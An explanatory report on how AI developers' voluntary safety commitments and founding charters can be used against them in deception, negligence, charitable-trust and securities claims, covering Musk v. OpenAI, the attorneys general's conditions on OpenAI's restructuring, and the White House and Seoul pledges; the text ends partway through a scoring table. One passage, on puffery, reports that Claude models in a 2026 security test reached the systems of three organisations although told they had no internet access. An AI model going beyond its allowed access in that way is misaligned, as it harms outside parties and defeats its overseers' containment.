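# How AI developers' public commitments are used against them

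## What AI developers have promised and how a promise can be used against them

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other AI developers have published founding charters, rules for customers, descriptions of how their models should respond, and safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and the safeguards those capabilities require. They wrote most of these texts before any law required them to. A public commitment is a published statement, made without legal compulsion, about what a developer will or will not do. The developer's exposure is the legal, commercial or reputational loss that the commitment can cause it. For example, in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 announcement of changes to its safety framework, OpenAI states that an AI system that reaches "High capability", meaning that it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, "must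 have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before OpenAI deploys it.

Suppose OpenAI released such a system and a criminal used it to shut down a hospital's computers. A state attorney general could argue that OpenAI had told the public its safeguards would be adequate, that they were not, and that customers therefore had not received what the company described. The hospital could sue for negligence and cite the same sentence as proof that OpenAI had foreseen the danger and knew what precaution to take. A campaign group could send the sentence to legislators with news reports of the attack, without going to court.

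OpenAI would probably reply to all of them by pointing to the word "sufficiently". A committee of its own safety staff reviews whether the safeguards meet the standard, and the company's leadership makes the final decision, so OpenAI largely judges for itself what is sufficient. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that, for safeguards against misuse, it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". OpenAI also promised in the *Preparedness Framework* to "show externally that the safeguards are sufficient", which leaves it less room because an outsider can check whether it published anything of the sort.

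### Promises, factual claims and warnings

The sentence about safeguards is a promise about future conduct. A promise is not false when it is published unless the company already intends to break it, so an opponent usually has to wait for a breach. Charters and safety frameworks consist largely of promises. Usage policies, the rules on what customers may use a model for, also contain promises, at least where a developer commits to holding every customer to the same limits.

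A factual claim about present safety is different because an opponent can immediately check it against what the company knew at the time. Anthropic has marketed its model Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has quoted this phrase in its policy work. Claims like this appear in marketing and in system cards, the reports on testing that developers publish with a new model. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, is harder to classify. A rule that the model should refuse some request is an aim, but a user could easily read it as a description of the product.

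AI developers also warn that their technology is dangerous. Executives give these warnings in essays and interviews, and companies preparing to sell shares include them in the prospectus. At the White House in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said, "The technology has very real risks" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its models' autonomous capabilities "could increase the potential for harm" (quoted in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). A warning doesn't commit the company to anything, but an opponent can use it as an admission, which is a party's own earlier statement used as evidence against it. Here, it is evidence that the company knew of the danger.

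One document may contain all of these. A safety framework typically names a danger, and in the same document the company may report that its current models do not pose that danger and promise to take certain steps when one does. A claimant therefore has to choose the sentence that suits the legal route.

### What a claimant has to prove

The routes below belong to US law, and their details vary from state to state.

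**Contract and promissory estoppel.** A contract claim is the most obvious route but usually a weak one. The claimant must show an agreement (an offer, an acceptance, and something of value given in exchange), terms definite enough for a court to apply, their own performance, a breach, and a resulting loss. A policy on a website is normally not an agreement, because the company did not offer it to anyone in particular and nobody gave anything in exchange for it. A customer whose signed agreement incorporates the policy has a much stronger claim. Promissory estoppel allows a court to enforce a promise without an exchange, but the claimant must prove a clear promise, reasonable and foreseeable reliance on it, and a loss caused by that reliance. A business that rebuilt its software because a developer promised continued access to a model might be able to prove all three. Someone who only read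 a safety framework and approved of it could not, because they did not act in reliance on it.

**Charitable trust.** Charitable trust law matters here because OpenAI began as a nonprofit. A charitable trust is property held for a stated public purpose, which its holders may not divert to private ends. The claimant must show that someone gave property for a charitable purpose, intending to bind the recipient to it, and that the recipient later used the property for something else. A charter or founding announcement is evidence of that purpose. The claimant must also have standing, the right to bring the case. That right belongs mainly to state attorneys general, with exceptions for people who have a special interest in the trust, such as its directors and, in some circumstances, its donors. Elon Musk, a founding donor who now runs a rival developer, sued OpenAI on this theory.

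**Deception.** Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a policy research centre, set out the three elements of deception in comments to the FTC in 2026. There must be a representation, omission or practice likely to mislead; the FTC must judge it from the standpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances; and it must be material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choice. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone. Materiality is also easier to establish for safety statements than for most others. *Deceptive and Unfair Practices*, a legal reference work, explains that the FTC presumes that express claims and claims significantly involving health or safety are material, though the company may rebut the presumption.

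Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, points out that FTC policy requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it. A favourable test result obtained afterwards does not fix a claim published without one. Private citizens cannot sue under Section 5, but every state has its own consumer protection statute, and many of those statutes let consumers sue. They also commonly allow an attorney general to seek a penalty for each violation, whereas a first Section 5 case more often ends in an order, with fines only if the company later breaches it.

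Section 5 also covers unfair practices, which the FTC can challenge even if the company made no promise. The FTC must then show that the practice seriously harmed consumers, or is likely to, that they had no reasonable way to avoid the harm, and that whatever good the practice does for them or for competition does not make up for it. Brinsa notes that general anxiety about advanced AI would not meet that test.

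To win a securities fraud claim under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule, an investor must prove that the defendant intentionally or recklessly made a material misstatement or omission in connection with the purchase or sale of a security, and that the investor relied on it and lost money because of it. State of mind is hard to prove because a broken safety promise looks much like a change of plan unless the investor can find documents showing that executives knew their statements were misleading when they made them. People who buy shares in a public offering have an easier claim under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which makes the issuer liable for material misstatements in the registration statement without proof of intent.

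A specific warning helps protect a company against claims by investors, who cannot easily say they were not told of the risk, but an injured user may quote the same warning as an admission. Even investors may have a claim if the company described a risk as something that might happen when it already had, because that can be misleading.

A claimant suing for negligence must prove that the company owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused an injury. A published warning helps to show that the injury was foreseeable. A safety framework helps to show breach, because courts ask what careful companies in the same business do. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, draws on legal work by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung to argue that voluntary commitments can supply this standard. Once a precaution is common in the industry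 and experts generally agree that it is good, a claimant can cite it as best practice, even against a developer that never promised it. Such custom is evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive.

A narrower version rests on an undertaking, a protective task that someone takes on voluntarily and must then perform with reasonable care. A developer that announces it will watch for users in crisis, and does so carelessly, may be liable if its carelessness increased the danger or if someone relied on the service. In either version, causation is hard to prove because the claimant must show that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm.

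**Statutes that adopt a company's own policy.** California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state attorney general must show that the Act covers the company and that the company either departed from its published framework or made a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The attorney general does not have to show that a customer was misled or that anyone was harmed. The penalty can reach $1 million per violation. Such a law makes the framework mandatory, but the company still chooses most of what goes into it.

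### Vague words and the overall impression

In nearly all of these routes, much depends on how definite the wording was. In law, puffery is praise or aspiration so general that no reasonable person would rely on it. "We care deeply about safety" is an example. A legal claim based on that statement tends to fail both because nobody can prove it false and because it is unlikely to decide which product anyone buys. Courts have dismissed some suits over corporate responsibility statements because the statements were puffery, and have allowed others to proceed.

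It is hard to tell where puffery stops. Sayyed (2026), in comments to the FTC for the think tank TechFreedom, treats the "express, falsifiable claim" as the settled case for enforcement. Brinsa notes that words such as "sandboxed" (cut off from outside systems) and "isolated" may be harmless puffery in one context and testable product claims in another. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had told Claude, in the instructions for a set of security tests, that Claude had no internet access. The test machines were connected, and Claude models got into the systems of three organisations. Brinsa acknowledges that those instructions were not advertising. However, a sales presentation might count as advertising if it assured a corporate buyer that AI agents run in contained environments.

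Under its 1983 Policy Statement on Deception, the FTC judges an advertisement by the "net impression that it is likely to make on the general populace", so a company cannot answer a deception claim simply by defending each sentence separately. The FTC considers the advertisement's words and their context, including how phrases and images sit next to each other, and it counts implied claims and omissions. If an implied meaning is not plain from the material itself, the FTC may require outside evidence of what reasonable consumers took from it. A page of careful qualifications can still deceive if an ordinary reader would come away wrongly believing that the company had tested its model and found it safe.

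An early and clear application of this test to AI is Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just "Voluntary"*, about the safety pledges that seven developers made at the White House in 2023. Most commentators described the pledges as unenforceable, but the law firm disagreed. It noted that senior officials of each company had affirmed the pledges in public, and that several companies had repeated them on their websites. The FTC can act when a company breaks a promise to consumers, whatever the medium. It had already done so with voluntary schemes, notably against companies that falsely claimed to comply with the Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield programmes for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. Kelley Drye conceded that words such as "developing" and "prioritizing" left the companies wiggle room, but said the FTC would ask what an ordinary consumer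 understood, "not [...] a contracts lawyer". State authorities have virtually identical powers.

The argument is strongest for concrete pledges, such as the one to test internally and externally for a list of risks. It has two weaknesses. First, Kelley Drye admitted that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so judges have seldom had to rule on the theory. Second, the companies the firm had in mind as precedents had told consumers or business partners that they met an existing standard, which is a factual claim. A pledge to a president about future work is further removed from a sale, and a developer would certainly argue that no one chose a chatbot because of it.

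### What the FTC has done since

The FTC has brought many deception cases about AI. A staff post published under its former chair Lina Khan listed actions against Evolv Technologies over an AI security screening product, IntelliVision over facial recognition software and accessiBe over a web accessibility tool. It also described the agency's allegation that NGL Labs, which ran an anonymous messaging app, had made deceptive claims about AI content moderation. The NGL case comes closest to one about a broken safety assurance. But all four cases concerned what a product on sale could do, not a safety framework or a pledge.

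In July, the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement on ideological slant in AI answers, and its reasoning could extend to safety. The agency's premise is that AI companies have represented "explicitly and implicitly" that their systems aim to achieve what users ask for and expect, as quoted in Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). ICLE doubts that this would support a case, because developers' terms warn users about errors and OpenAI has stated that accuracy "will never reach 100%". According to Holland & Knight's (2026) summary, the FTC's position is that a disclosure must be clear and conspicuous enough to change what consumers expect, and that a company cannot bury it in the terms of service. A warning that answers may be wrong also has little bearing on whether a company ran the safety tests it said it would run.

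On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump promising internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called it "morally binding". Duball found no enforcement mechanism in the announcement and noted that Trump left the FTC off his list of agencies that would deal with misuse. By Kelley Drye's reasoning, the accord might still be enforceable against a company that told its customers about it and then ignored it.

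The FTC confirmed the next day that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, also remarked on the timing. It was probably a coincidence, since the agency had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). On 14 October the agency sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, which a spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for marketing materials as well as records of security incidents and safeguards, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*. The request for marketing materials suggests that the agency is at least considering a deception case, since it would need to compare what the companies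 told customers with what their records show.

A subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing, and as of early December 2026 there is no public sign that the FTC has sued a developer for breaking one of the AI pledges. Kelley Drye predicted in 2023 that the agency "probably will" find ways to enforce them. A group of state attorneys general did sue OpenAI on the day the subpoenas went out, alleging under consumer protection laws that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

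### Reputational exposure

A company's statements can also harm it without any legal claim. Reputational exposure is the loss of trust, customers, staff or political goodwill that follows when people conclude that a company has not lived up to what it said. Critics do not have to prove reliance or damage, and puffery is no defence against them. If anything, the lofty phrases that a judge would dismiss as meaningless are the most useful to quote in a headline.

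Changing its mind openly does little to protect a company from criticism. In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed that commitment in 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Wildeford accepts that the change may have been justified, but sees it as part of a pattern in which companies make bold ethical commitments under public scrutiny and retreat from them when their interests shift. He also thinks the immediate penalty for doing so is small and depends on whether governments and the public are paying attention.

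Critics can accuse a company of hypocrisy only if it made the commitment. A weapons manufacturer that never promised not to work on military AI has no promise to retract. A developer that makes no commitments can still face some legal claims. An injured person can sue for negligence and point to the precautions that its competitors adopted, and the FTC can allege an unfair practice. But those claims require an actual or likely injury, while a charge of hypocrisy requires only evidence of the commitment, such as an old web page.

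## Musk v. OpenAI: a rival sues over a founding mission

Elon Musk was one of OpenAI's founders and largest early donors. He left its board in February 2018 and in 2023 started xAI, a rival developer. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, alleging that they had taken money he gave to a charity and used it to build a business for themselves. He lost in May 2026 because he had waited too long to sue. By then the attorneys general of California and Delaware, acting independently of his case, had used OpenAI's stated mission to obtain binding conditions on how the company runs itself.

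### What the founding texts promised

OpenAI introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company. OpenAI (2015) wrote that its aim was to advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Much of the rest of the announcement expresses hopes ("We're hoping to grow OpenAI into such an institution"). The wording also differs between copies, so a dated copy is useful to anyone quoting the announcement in court. The text now on OpenAI's website calls for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", but in the press release as Conn (2015) reproduced it that day in *OpenAI Announced*, the phrase ends "as is possible safely".

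The certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI filed in Delaware three days before the announcement, carries more legal weight. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity registry includes a copy. Article Third says the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person" and "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The words "seek to" and "when applicable" leave OpenAI considerable discretion over releasing its software freely. Article Fifth, which has no such qualifiers, dedicates the corporation's property "irrevocably" to its charitable purposes and forbids any of its income or assets from benefiting a director, an officer or any other private person. The founders chose to set up a charity, and the law then bound them to its terms. OpenAI also told the tax authority in 2016 that it did "not plan to play any role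 in developing commercial products", according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, after Musk had left the board. In it, OpenAI declares that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" (a fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests first). OpenAI also makes an unusual promise about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits "to stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The Charter's commitment to openness is weaker than that of the earlier texts, because OpenAI predicted in it that safety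 and security concerns would reduce its publishing. The Charter was of limited use to Musk because it contains no promise to remain a nonprofit and appeared after he had given most of his money.

### From contract to charitable trust

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024. He argued that the founders' emails and the certificate together formed a "Founding Agreement", and that OpenAI had broken it by licensing its technology to Microsoft and keeping it closed. OpenAI denied that any such agreement existed. Musk withdrew the suit in June and filed another in federal court on 5 August. By November he had added xAI and a former OpenAI director, Shivon Zilis, as plaintiffs, and the complaint contained twenty-six claims, some under antitrust law. Fortune (2024) described his chances as "grim".

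Musk's contract theory did not persuade the court to stop OpenAI's conversion before trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied his request on 4 March 2025 in *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Musk's evidence for a contract was mostly email. In June 2015 Altman had sent him a plan for a nonprofit "for the good of the world", and Musk had answered, "Agree on all." In September 2017, when the others were considering a for-profit, Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. The judge found that, apart from such emails, "no contract or gifting document with terms and conditions exists".

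A public mission statement does little to fill that gap. Like a policy on a website, it is not an agreement, and a court could hardly identify the day a company stopped benefiting humanity. These problems matter much less in a charitable trust claim, because it requires a gift rather than a bargain and charitable purposes are usually broad and public. Gonzalez Rogers also noted that California courts prefer to treat a gift as creating a trust rather than as having conditions attached.

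She still called the existence of a trust "debatable" and Musk's likelihood of success "a toss-up". But when she considered the public interest, she quoted the certificate at length and reasoned that if a trust existed, an injunction protecting it would benefit the public. She also saw nothing unfair in briefly freezing OpenAI's corporate form, because Altman and Brockman had "made foundational commitments foreswearing any intent to use OpenAI" to enrich themselves. She offered an expedited trial on the issue. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor quoted in NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit* (2025), took her to mean "that there might well be a charitable trust" but that she needed more evidence.

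In October 2025 the judge made Musk choose between two overlapping claims, breach of an implied contract and unjust enrichment. He kept unjust enrichment, the claim that a defendant wrongly kept a benefit received at someone else's expense. OpenAI then asked her to decide the case without a trial. She declined in January 2026, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

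OpenAI had argued that a donor cannot enforce a charitable trust, and that Musk had paid through intermediaries, chiefly donor-advised funds, whose managers legally own the money once a donor has paid it in. Gonzalez Rogers rejected both points. OpenAI's better argument was that Musk had given money to a charity for its general purposes, which does not create a trust as a gift for a specific purpose, such as medical research at a hospital, would. Musk said that he had attached two terms, that OpenAI stay open source and that it stay a nonprofit. The judge left it to trial whether he had, but she held that a donor's purpose could be specific enough even when it matched what the organisation already existed to do. OpenAI's description of itself could therefore help to define the trust. A private claimant can probably get no more than this from a mission statement, and only if they gave property.

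Sources differ on how much Musk gave. In her March 2025 order, the judge referred to "undisputed $44+ million donations", consistent with the $44.6 million Fortune had reported. In January 2026, she put the total at about $38 million, including quarterly payments of $5 million and $12.7 million for office rent. The lower figure is more reliable because she took it from financial evidence the parties had exchanged since the earlier order, and reporters at the trial also used it.

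### Brockman's journal and the trial

The same exchange of evidence produced Brockman's private notes from 2017, which gave Musk a rare record of what an executive thought of a promise he had just made. In November 2017, after Brockman and Altman had assured Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit, Brockman wrote that they could not say they were committed: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a declared social purpose.) He also wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and that converting it without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

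Gonzalez Rogers held that a jury could read the notes as evidence of an intent to deceive. The notes could also mean that Brockman was uneasy about making a promise he might not keep and had not yet settled on a plan. OpenAI did not announce its for-profit subsidiary until March 2019. Musk's fraud claims survived the January ruling, but the May verdict covered only the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach.

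The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told jurors, "You can't steal a charity." He compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and begun selling the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Molo questioned Brockman about the "morally bankrupt" entry. Brockman disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified about the board's brief removal of Altman in 2023, which Musk's side offered as evidence that Altman was not candid.

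Musk first sought three times the amount he had donated. By the trial, he was asking the court to award up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and dismantle the for-profit company. Directing the money to the nonprofit fitted a trust claim better and made him look less self-interested. In April, OpenAI had objected that his request to remove Altman raised a host of new issues just weeks before trial, according to *OpenAI Says Musk Remedy Shift Leaves 'No Case Left To Try'* (Perlman, 2026).

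OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had given his money without conditions and had supported a for-profit arm. The emails partly supported them, since Musk had once proposed that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". They said he wanted control, left when the others refused it, and sued only after OpenAI had succeeded and he had a competing company to promote. In February 2025 he had led a $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI's assets, which Gonzalez Rogers thought undermined his claim that a transfer would cause irreparable harm. A competitor can still enforce a trust, but the rivalry gave jurors a reason to doubt Musk's motives and a possible explanation for why he had waited to sue.

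Musk's delay in suing decided the case. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, so his claim was too late if he knew, or should have known, of the breach before August 2021. Altman had sent him draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft". He replied that these disclosures had hidden how much was changing. The subsidiary's supposed cap on profits was above $250 billion, and OpenAI had moved substantially all of its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. He argued that the breach was complete, or at least visible to him, only in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and the cap was removed.

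On 18 May, nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury was only advisory, but the judge immediately adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. Announcing a change of course may do little to spare a company criticism, but it can help a great deal in court because it starts the time limit for suing over the change.

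### What the court did not decide

No court has ruled on whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust, whether he attached the two terms he described, or whether OpenAI broke them. Courts also have not decided whether Altman and Brockman unjustly enriched themselves or whether Microsoft helped them. The judge had begun hearing evidence on remedies when the verdict came, but she never ruled on them.

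Lawyers for both sides made claims to reporters that the verdict does not support. William Savitt, for OpenAI, said the jury had found Musk's stories to be "not facts", but the verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) reproduced, contains answers only to the questions about timing. Molo, for Musk, said the evidence on the trust strongly favoured his client, but no jury has decided that question either. The law professors Murray and Andhov (2026) concluded in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce the rules that govern nonprofits.

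Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and his lawyers were preparing the appeal in late May, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026). As of early December 2026, there is no report of a ruling. He would have difficulty winning, because appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact and Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for this one. The antitrust claims, which she had set aside for a possible second phase, may also complicate the timing, since a party can normally appeal only after the trial court has resolved every claim. A notice of appeal from July 2026 was filed in a different case, xAI's suit over trade secrets.

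### What the attorneys general obtained

State attorneys general do not face Musk's problem of proving a right to sue. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Jennings opened a review in October 2024, after news broke that OpenAI planned to restructure. The original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

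Critics used OpenAI's own words against the plan. In April 2025 Not For Private Gain, a coalition that took its name from the certificate, wrote to Jennings and to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. *An Open Letter* argued that OpenAI's stated purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits everyone ("building AGI is not its mission"), and that removing the nonprofit's control would betray that purpose. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The coalition replied that this "might be a step in the right direction" but that it needed more detail, and set out its remaining concerns (Not For Private Gain, 2025). Delaware attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. The critics' letter and the judge's March order may have added pressure, but it is hard to say how much.

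In October 2025 both states agreed not to oppose a revised plan, under which the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. In return, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would appoint the company's directors and could remove them, and that on safety and security questions those directors could consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. It also agreed that a safety committee of the nonprofit's board could halt a model's release even if the model fell within OpenAI's own risk thresholds, and that the committee's chair could not sit on the company's board. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires public reports at least once a year and 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or mission.

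The Charter acquired a new legal status. California requires the company to publish the Charter as the statement of the principles it "will use to execute the Mission". Delaware lists the use of those principles among the commitments it secured. The California agreement gives a San Francisco court authority over disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. But the clearest duty in the California text is to publish the Charter, and a state trying to enforce the Charter's promise to stop competing would still have to argue about which rival project counts as "value-aligned".

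Some doubt that the conditions will change much in practice. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory because there is no evidence" that it has ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit owns 26 per cent of the company, slightly less than Microsoft. Murray and Andhov describe the result as a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder. OpenAI presents this arrangement as a strength because the charity's stake grows with the company's success, and it has announced an initial $25 billion philanthropy programme. The safety committee's power to stop a release is the most concrete gain, but its value depends on whether the committee ever uses it against the company's wishes.

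OpenAI has meanwhile made its promises vaguer. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared OpenAI's annual tax filings and found that in 2024 the company cut its mission to a single sentence that doesn't mention safety. On 26 April 2026, just before the trial, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, published five principles, among them "democratization" and "adaptability". They include no promise to stop competing, only an expectation that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts". Euronews (2026) compared the new text with the Charter and reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer rival. That goes slightly too far, since Altman did not withdraw or even mention the Charter, and the agreement with California still obliges OpenAI to publish it. There is no direct evidence that the litigation prompted the vaguer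 language, though such language would surely be easier to defend in court.

### The subpoenas to critics

OpenAI also used the Musk case to demand documents from its critics. In 2025 it sent subpoenas to several nonprofits that had opposed the restructuring, including Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' promises. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said in October that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena to his home. In it, OpenAI asked for his private communications with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was then promoting SB 53, the California law on safety frameworks, and Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its opponents.

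Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas. He said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's request for an injunction, and that OpenAI was entitled to ask who was funding such groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Encode and The Midas Project both said that Musk did not fund them. Kwon gave a fair reason to ask about money and contacts with Musk, but it is much harder to see why OpenAI needed Encode's correspondence about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that the episode did not seem great. OpenAI had promised to put humanity's interests first, and the subpoenas gave its critics stronger material than most of them could have found in the Charter.

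### What a failed suit can cost

*Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Jeremy Kahn, a Fortune journalist, who had long assumed that "the lawsuit itself was the whole point", whether or not Musk won. Musk's motive is uncertain, but the suit hurt OpenAI before it failed. Brockman's notes are now public, as is a 2018 email in which Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. Later claimants can use this material without obtaining it themselves. Florida's attorney general has since relied on the founding statements in his own suit. OpenAI's leaders also had to prepare for a share listing while a court considered whether to break up the company.

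The case does not seem to have alarmed investors much. OpenAI completed its restructuring while the case was pending, and it was valued at $852 billion at the time of the verdict. The case also had downsides for Musk, since the evidence exposed his plan to attach OpenAI to Tesla and OpenAI brought counterclaims against him.

Most of the damage came from the claims reaching trial. To get that far, Musk needed a record of donations and assurances that a judge thought worth putting to a jury. His company xAI had no comparable record in its trade-secret case against OpenAI. A different judge found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to steal secrets, and dismissed the suit in June 2026, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). xAI appealed the following month, according to MLex's *xAI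 appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

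## The White House and Seoul pledges: campaigners keep score

Musk's case reached trial because he had given OpenAI money. AI companies received nothing in return for the safety pledges they made to the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, and the pledges came with no system for checking whether the companies kept them. Researchers and campaigners have done some of the checking by comparing the pledges with what the companies publish.

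### What the companies signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first White House commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The September text, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, contains eight promises. The companies would test their models for dangerous behaviour, with help from outside experts, and work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments. They would guard their model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it) and reward outsiders who report flaws. They would also develop ways to identify AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on their models, study risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

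Some of these promises are specific enough to check. A company must let only staff whose jobs require it access model weights, and it must run a programme to detect insider threats. Its reports on new models should include the safety evaluations it conducted, significant limitations, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. But the companies did not commit to a deadline for publishing those reports. Other promises are so loose that almost any company could claim to have kept them. For example, the signatories "commit generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children.

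The companies also limited which models the promises covered and how long they would last. In July 2023, the promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any that a company had yet released. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best, a threshold that models from a company behind the leaders can reach much more easily. The companies intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", but didn't specify whose regulations would count. A company could now argue that California's SB 53 has replaced part of its pledge, although that law is about catastrophic risk and hardly covers watermarks or bug bounties.

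On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit. The sixteen original signatories included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, as well as companies that had not signed at the White House, such as xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The main promise, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the original text, was that each company would publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The framework would define the level of risk the company considered intolerable. If the company could not keep a model's risks below that level, it would "not [...] develop or deploy" the model.

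That is a more demanding promise than any made at the White House, but each company sets its own threshold. The commitments to openness also have exceptions. Paragraph VII requires companies to be transparent about how they carry out the pledge, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Paragraph VIII requires them to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments help assess the risks of their models. The Seoul commitments have no expiry date, and a company may change its approach if it publicly explains why.

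### Scoring the White House pledges

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen White House signatories. They turned the wording of the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations. They used only evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two researchers scored every company separately. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

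The average was 53 per cent. No company satisfied every indicator, and the earlier signatories generally did better.

| Signed | Score of each company (per cent) |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon 67, Meta 67, Inflection 37 |
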